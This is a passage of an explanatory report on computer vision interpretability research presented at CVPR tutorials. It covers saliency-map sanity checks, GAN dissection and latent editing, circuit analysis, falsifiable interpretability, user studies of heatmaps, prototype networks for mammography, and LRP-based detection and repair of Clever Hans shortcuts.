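Later work has made the model test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed a version in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that guided backpropagation also did better than plain gradients at identifying regions that lowered the score when blurred. Alexander Binder had spoken in Seoul, and his co-author Wojciech Samek would speak in 2021.

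Binder and colleagues gave two reasons to distrust rankings based on the test. First, noisy heatmaps score well on it. Two heatmaps of random specks have almost nothing in common, so a method that produces specks appears highly sensitive to the weights, and gradients in these networks do resemble noise. Second, randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no upper layer can use it, so an accurate heatmap should leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation.

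The test is still good evidence against a method whose heatmaps hardly change, but it is poor evidence that one passing method is better than another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be useless for a practical task. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the model test but leaves out a common similarity measure because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

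Fong advised researchers who develop heatmap methods to design and evaluate them critically. Fong advised other people who use heatmaps to assume that their model has failures and to use heatmaps to understand those failures.

Binder (2019) gave a good example of this in the Seoul talk *Explaining deep learning for identifying structures and biases in computer vision*. The talk used layer-wise relevance propagation, another tracing method, to show that a network partly recognised aeroplanes by the padding at the edges of the pictures. Replacing the padding with noise sharply lowered the aeroplane scores. Comparing the network's predictions with the labels could not have revealed the problem, because the test pictures had the same padding.

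A heatmap is also the same for every reader. In *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games*, Akata (2020) described a program that learns from repeated games what its partner can perceive. With a colour-blind partner, it learns to pick out a bird by the cone shape of its beak instead of the beak's red colour.

### Editing what a generator draws

Zhou's talks from 2019 to 2021 were about GANs. Switching off a unit in a GAN's generator changes the picture it produces, so anyone can see the effect more easily than a change in a classifier's score.

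In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) adapted Network Dissection to generators. Generated images have no labels, so they used another network to outline 336 kinds of object in them, then compared the outlines with each unit's activation map. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units, out of 512 in its layer, that matched tables or their parts. Units for objects were common in the middle layers, while the late layers had units for edges, colours and materials, which is roughly the reverse of the order in a classifier.

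To find out whether such units cause the objects, Bau and colleagues forced a set of units $U$ to zero in one copy of a picture and to a fixed high value in another. They measured the difference:

$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{on}})] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_{\text{off}})]$

Here $s_c$ marks where the object $c$ appears, and the averages run over many pictures and positions. If trees appear at 30% of the positions with the units on and at 5% with them off, the difference is 0.25, which the researchers scaled by how common trees are. A single unit rarely controlled an object, so they searched by computer for the set of units with the largest effect. In pictures of churches, switching off more of the tree units removed more of the trees and left the buildings in place. Switching the same units on elsewhere in a picture added trees that suited their surroundings. Bau and colleagues also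 found units that produced visual flaws, and switching those off improved the pictures.

Lighting and age are harder to control in this way because they affect the whole picture. For these, Zhou worked with the generator's input. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, often 512 of them, into a picture $G(z)$. Each list is a point in the latent space. Yang, Shen and Zhou (2019), in *Semantic Hierarchy Emerges in Deep Generative Representations for Scene Synthesis*, looked for directions in this space that change one attribute, and Zhou (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Generative Models for Interactive AI Content Creation*, explained the procedure:

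1. The computer generates many bedrooms from random points $z$.
2. An existing classifier $F$ scores each picture for an attribute, such as indoor lighting.
3. The computer fits a flat boundary in the latent space that separates the points for indoor lighting from those for natural lighting.
4. The direction $n$ is the one at right angles to the boundary.

To turn up the lamps in any bedroom, the computer replaces $G(z)$ with $G(z + \lambda n)$. If $n$ has length 1, this moves $z$ a distance $\lambda$ straight towards the indoor side and leaves its position along the boundary unchanged. A negative $\lambda$ moves it the other way.

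A boundary can exist for an attribute that the generator doesn't really control, so Yang and colleagues also measured how much the edit changed the classifier's score:

$\Delta a = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max\left(F(G(z_k + n)) - F(G(z_k)),\, 0\right)$

This is a sensible check, but $F$ both supplies the labels and evaluates the result, so any errors in $F$ could affect both steps. Directions can also overlap, and Zhou listed separating related attributes as an open problem.

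In *Exploring and Exploiting Interpretable Semantics in GANs* (2020), Zhou showed that the same kind of edit could add clouds to a landscape, make a face look younger or turn it toward the camera. In StyleGAN, a generator that receives input at every layer, edits to the first layers changed a room's layout, edits to the next few turned a bedroom into a living room, and edits to later layers changed lighting and colour.

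Editing a real photograph is harder, because the computer must first find a point $z$ that reproduces it. One method adjusted 14 lists of 512 numbers instead of one, which made the copies much better. But a generator trained only on faces could now copy other pictures, and adding a smile or glasses to a copied face worked badly. Zhou attributed this to the new points lying outside the region the generator had learned to use, so his group kept the search close to that region.

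Researchers can also find directions without labels, for example by choosing the $n$ that most changes an early layer's output. But Zhou said it was unclear how to evaluate these directions or compare the methods that produce them.

### Reading the weights

Chris Olah had a more ambitious aim than the other speakers in 2020. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, he asked whether people could reverse engineer a network, as a programmer might work out what unfamiliar code does. That requires understanding the units first and then the weights that connect them. Most of the work was on InceptionV1, a CNN for recognising objects.

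Olah's example of a unit was neuron 4b:409. The photographs that activate it most strongly show dogs' heads, but it could be responding to snouts, or to a texture of fur found only on the head. Feature visualization can help separate these possibilities. It starts with an image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. If the unit detected only fur, the final image could be a sheet of fur. The image for 4b:409 combined a snout, eyes and fur in a consistent arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects dogs' heads.

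Without restrictions, the computer tends to produce images unlike any photograph, so researchers add a preference for natural-looking ones. Vedaldi had warned in Seoul that the resulting images reflect this preference as well as the network. If a GAN supplies the preference, a realistic image may reveal more about the GAN than about the network. Olah's group therefore also used other tests, such as rotating a curve and measuring how a supposed curve detector responds at each angle.

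Researchers can interpret the weights between units once they know what the units detect. First-layer weights are easy to interpret because they apply directly to pixels, but a weight of 0.8 between two unknown units in later layers means very little. If one unit detects windows, another detects wheels, and a third has large positive weights for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part, the third is probably a car detector, and the weights show how it works. The three units and the weights between them would form a small circuit.

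Olah estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. Some had been puzzling at first, such as units that detect a boundary between fine and coarse patterns. Others were polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several different things. Unit 66 from Fong's Net2Vec talk, which responds to sheep, horses and cows, was a mild case because those animals have a lot in common. A unit that responds to unrelated things is a bigger problem for studying circuits, because a large weight from it could be there for any one of them. Olah did not know how common such units were or why they formed. He also said there might be "hidden features" that researchers never notice because each is spread thinly over many neurons.

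Olah acknowledged the sceptics, including Morcos and colleagues, and asked how the group could know it was not fooling itself. One check was to edit a circuit and see whether the network's behaviour changed as expected. Removing a detector for heads and necks that face right caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This is the same kind of test as the earlier ablation, but with a more specific prediction about what should go wrong.

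The other check was to build a circuit by hand. Members of the group wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, based on their understanding of the network instead of training. The last of these neurons were curve detectors, which Olah showed alongside the ones the network had learned. This is a demanding test, since a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that did something else. But curve detectors are in the early layers, where the group already understood most of the neurons.

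Olah ended with a challenge to "fully understand" a single network, which nobody had done for a nontrivial network. InceptionV1 was the obvious candidate, though Olah was unsure how to define success. Another open question was how to extend this analysis to very large models. One idea was to study the differences between networks, so that researchers would not have to start over with each new one.

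## 2021 and after: criticism of the methods, and later use of the slides

Olah had asked in 2020 how his group could know it was not fooling itself. At the 2021 tutorial, Ari Morcos gave a lecture on that problem. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos (2021) argued that researchers too often trust an explanation because it looks right, and urged them to turn their intuitions into claims that an experiment could refute. Cynthia Rudin wanted to build networks that people can follow from the start instead of explaining finished ones. Wojciech Samek defended explaining finished networks, provided that people can do something useful with the explanations.

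### Turning an intuition into a test

Morcos's first example of a misleading intuition was the bell curve. In one dimension, most points lie near the centre, but in 10,000 dimensions, with a standard bell curve along each, almost every point lies between 98 and 102 units from the centre. Each coordinate is still small, but the 10,000 squared coordinates add up to about 10,000, and the distance from the centre is the square root of that sum, or about 100.

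Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in a position paper with the same title as the talk, gave a related example from feature visualization. If a neuron responds to random static, a search for its ideal image may produce a plain grey square, which is the average of all static images but looks like none of them.

The lecture's main example concerned feature-selective neurons, which respond to one kind of thing, such as faces or curves. Morcos started with the claim that these neurons are the foundation of how a network functions. No experiment could refute this claim, because "foundation" has no clear meaning.

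The second version predicts that researchers will find selective neurons if selectivity is important. This prediction could turn out to be false, but it is still weak, because researchers who found none might have used the wrong method, and a few selective neurons would probably appear by chance. Finding them also wouldn't show that the network uses them.

The third version is a causal claim. If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, switching off selective neurons should lower accuracy. But switching off any neuron might do that, so the experiment needs a baseline.

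The fourth version supplies one and adds a rival hypothesis. If the network relies on selective single neurons, removing a neuron should reduce accuracy in proportion to its selectivity. If the network relies more on features spread across several neurons, removing a selective mixture of neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing single ones. Morcos listed wordiness as this version's only drawback.

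Even the fourth version would not have settled the earlier dispute over ablation, because it does not specify whether accuracy is averaged over all classes or measured on a single class. Morcos included Zhou and colleagues' single-class results in the lecture. The comparison also somewhat favours mixtures, since researchers can search for the best mixture while the neurons are fixed.

### Whether heatmaps help people predict a network

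Morcos also recommended that researchers test whether the methods they design to help people actually do so. For heatmaps, the lecture cited two user studies alongside the randomisation tests by Adebayo and colleagues.

In 2017, Arjun Chandrasekaran's group worked on models that answer questions about pictures. For a 2018 paper on the same subject, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues recruited 280 online workers. Each worker saw one question, such as "Is it raining?", with 100 pictures. Some had to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Without help they were right 62.7% of the time, while always predicting a correct answer would have scored 58.3%. Workers who were told after each of the first 50 pictures how the model had done scored 13 percentage points higher on the other 50. Other workers had to predict the model's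 exact answer, and the same feedback raised their accuracy from 21% to 51%.

Heatmaps made no statistically significant difference to either task, with or without feedback. The 280 workers were split among many conditions, so the study could have missed a small benefit, but it probably would have detected one as large as the benefit of feedback.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a small benefit from heatmaps. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones and the network's results on them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples. The group with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the group without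 (p = 0.045). The difference is less than one photograph in 14, and the p-value is only just below the usual cut-off of 0.05.

Participants mostly failed to foresee the network's mistakes. They predicted correctly for 79.4% of the photographs that the network classified correctly, but for only 36.7% of those where it missed the animal. Heatmaps did change what participants noticed. Of the features that participants with heatmaps thought mattered to the network, 84% were things a heatmap can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% for participants without heatmaps. But properties of the whole picture, such as contrast, can also affect the network, and a heatmap cannot highlight them.

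### Networks that compare cases

In *Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, Rudin argued that heatmaps do not explain neural networks at all. One slide showed two heatmaps for a photograph of a husky, one for the answer "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". They looked much alike, so a viewer could not tell from them why the first answer was right and the second absurd. Rudin was mainly concerned with medicine. A doctor is responsible for deciding to order a biopsy, but cannot check how a black-box model reached its answer or tell whether it will still work after the hospital changes its equipment.

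Rudin's main alternative was the prototype network, which classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. In an example from the talk, a network identified a red-bellied woodpecker. One part of the bird had a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype from that species, which the network multiplied by a weight of 1.180 to get 7.669 points. All the prototypes together gave 32.736 points for the red-bellied woodpecker and 16.886 for the red-cockaded woodpecker. This sum is the calculation the network uses to classify the picture, rather than a post-hoc explanation.

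Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, adapted the design to breast masses on mammograms. Rudin was one of the researchers. Their network first judges the edge, or margin, of a mass, as radiologists do:

1. Ordinary filters turn the picture of the mass into a 14 by 14 grid, with 512 numbers at each position.
2. The network compares every position with 11 prototypes, each a list of 512 numbers from a training mammogram. Four represent sharply defined margins, three represent blurred ones and four represent spiky ones.
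3. It converts the squared distance $d$ between a position and a prototype into a similarity score, $s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 0.1 gives about 2.4, and a distance of 10 gives about 0.1.
4. For each prototype, it averages the nine highest scores. A weighted sum of these averages gives a score for each type of margin.
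5. It combines the three margin scores into a malignancy score:

$y_{\text{malignant}} = -16\,y_{\text{sharp}} - 10\,y_{\text{blurred}} + 6\,y_{\text{spiky}}$

A final formula turns this into a probability. A radiologist can see which part of the margin matched which training case and overrule the network if the match looks wrong.

The first version was accurate but relied on parts of the image unrelated to the margin. Barnett and colleagues had a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images, and during training they penalised prototypes that matched anything outside those areas. Afterwards, 94% of the most strongly matching area lay within the lesion, compared with 51% for the original prototype design.

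They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For margins, their network scored 0.951 and VGG-16, a conventional network, scored 0.947. For malignancy, their network scored 0.84, VGG-16 scored 0.87 and radiologists scored 0.91.

Rudin concluded that there was no scientific evidence of a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy in deep learning. The margin results fit that view, but the malignancy results are less clear. With 75 test cases, the plausible range for the new network was 0.74 to 0.94, so the study could neither establish a loss of accuracy nor rule out a substantial one. Barnett and colleagues suggested that VGG-16 might have used breast density as a proxy for age. They regarded age as a confounder, though it helps predict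 cancer.

Rudin also reported results for 200 species of birds. Single prototype networks scored between 76.1% and 80.2%, and single conventional networks between 74.6% and 82.3%. Several prototype networks combined reached 84.8%, but a fair comparison would also combine several conventional networks.

The mammography study has other limits. Barnett and colleagues left out masses with obscured margins, which made up 579 of their 1,136 images. They also noted that doctors recommend a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer exceeds 2%, so lowering the estimate from 95% to 5% would not change the recommendation. They had not yet tested whether the explanations helped radiologists, as Morcos had asked. Two margins count as "similar" when the 512 numbers the network computes for each are close, so a radiologist can see that the margins match but not always which property they share.

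Rudin's second approach, concept whitening, changes a layer so that each chosen concept lies along its own axis. It replaces batch normalisation, which Bau and colleagues had found to weaken such alignment, and uses labelled examples of each concept to align the axes. Rudin reported that it needed only one more pass through the training data and left accuracy about the same. In the early layers, though, an axis may capture only a concept's typical colours. For example, a picture of an aeroplane with warm colours started along the "bed" axis and moved towards "airplane" in later layers.

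### Explanations that lead to repairs

In *XXAI*, Samek (2021) judged explanations by their use: they are good if they "provide some additional (measurable) advantage". Samek's main method was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Binder had used in Seoul. LRP starts with the network's score for a class and divides it among the units in the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, give the basic rule:

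$R_i = \sum_j \dfrac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$'s activation. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The total stays the same at each layer, so the pixel scores add up to the original score.

The basic rule works badly when contributions nearly cancel out. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2, and the total relevance to divide between them is 6, they receive 18 and −12. A variant called LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 1, it doubles the 3 to 6, so the inputs receive 9 and −3, which still add up to 6.

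*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows that in a common type of network without constant terms, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its gradient. Much of what the method adds therefore comes from the variants of that rule. Deep Taylor decomposition, the theory behind the variants, approximates each unit's relevance by a straight-line function near a reference point. Different reference points lead to different rules, so the theory justifies a family of heatmaps instead of a single correct one.

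Pixel-flipping tests whether a heatmap identifies the pixels the network relies on. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes the procedure. The computer replaces pixels one at a time with zeros or random values, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most relevant. The faster the network's score falls, the better the heatmap. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), which used an early version of the test, reports that LRP identified important regions better than gradient heatmaps did. Like the blurring methods, the test relies on unnatural pictures. A good result also doesn't mean that people will understand the heatmap. Alqaraawi and colleagues had used LRP to make their heatmaps.

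Samek's strongest example in favor of heatmaps was a fault that accuracy scores had missed. Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin, became famous in the early 1900s for appearing to do arithmetic, but he was reading his questioners' faces. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), he could not answer without seeing them. Researchers now use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer from the wrong evidence.

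Lapuschkin and colleagues found such a model on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to compare classifiers. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precisions of 81.6% and 80.5%. LRP heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider for the neural network, but for the Fisher vector classifier they highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag.

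The researchers then edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added it to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap alone, and they meet Morcos's standard, because they could have refuted the hypothesis that the heatmap suggested.

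Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps this way, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It makes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones. For horses it found four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, tags on upright pictures, and tags on wide ones. It also uncovered the padding fault that Binder described in Seoul, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps themselves.

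Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended the SpRAy search to ImageNet and found watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons. A person still has to judge each group of images. In the class "swimming trunks", the two most distinctive groups were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third, which showed men's bare chests, looked like a fault. The search can also miss faults. In a test on handwritten digits, they coloured a fifth of the examples of one digit at a time. The network trained on coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, but SpRAy did not reveal the problem.

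Anders and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first adds the misleading feature to pictures of other classes and continues training, so that the feature no longer helps to identify one class. They tested this by adding the feature to every test picture. For the cutting pattern on jigsaw puzzles, accuracy fell sharply with ordinary extra training but was about 50% with the repair. For the garbage-truck watermark, the repair made little difference, but the watermark had hardly affected the original network.

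The second repair, which Samek presented in the talk, needs no retraining. The researchers find a direction $v$, of length 1, that separates a layer's activations for pictures with the feature from those without it. They then insert this step into the network:

$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$

Here $x$ is the layer's activations for a picture and $z$ is the average for clean pictures. The step sets every picture's component along $v$ to that of $z$ and leaves all other directions unchanged. For example, if $v$ is the first axis, $x$ is (5, 2) and $z$ is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). This assumes that no other useful information lies along $v$. If tags and horses shared a direction, the repair would also remove some of the evidence for horses.

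A successful repair may lower a model's benchmark score, because the test pictures contain the same misleading features as the training pictures. A developer who looks only at accuracy could therefore keep the faulty model.

Rudin used Clever Hans as a warning against black boxes, and Samek used the same effect to show that explanations can expose a black box's faults. The mammography study supports both to some extent. The first prototype network had relied on the wrong parts of the picture despite its understandable design, but the researchers could see the fault in the prototypes' matches and correct it. Rudin's approach has an advantage in decisions about individual patients, because the doctor sees the evidence the network actually used. Samek's approach may be the only practical one for a large network already in use, and its findings are most convincing when someone has tested them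 by editing the input.

### Later tutorials and reuse in teaching

In January 2026, the 2021 edition was still the newest on CVPR's front page for the series. The conference continued to cover interpretability in other tutorials and workshops, beginning with Zhou and colleagues' 2022 tutorial on human-centred AI. A 2023 tutorial, *All Things ViTs*, covered attention in vision transformers, a newer kind of network. A workshop series called *Explainable AI for Computer Vision* began in 2022, and a 2025 workshop, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, was closer to Olah's subject.

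The clearest case of reuse is a slide deck by Xinshuo Weng, who credited most of the slides to "CVPR 2018 tutorial and Stanford". Weng must have worked directly from the tutorial's material, but the joint credit doesn't show how many of the slides came from it.

Reading lists are weaker evidence, since students may never have opened the links. Christian Rupprecht listed the 2018 tutorial as further reading for a vision lecture in 2025. Rupprecht works in the same Oxford research group as Vedaldi, so his listing is not evidence that the tutorial had spread far from its speakers. The organisers of a 2022 seminar listed the 2020 edition.

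Many more courses could cover the same methods without using the tutorials. For example, a 2026 lecture at Georgia Tech draws on the underlying papers, which a lecturer could easily have found elsewhere.
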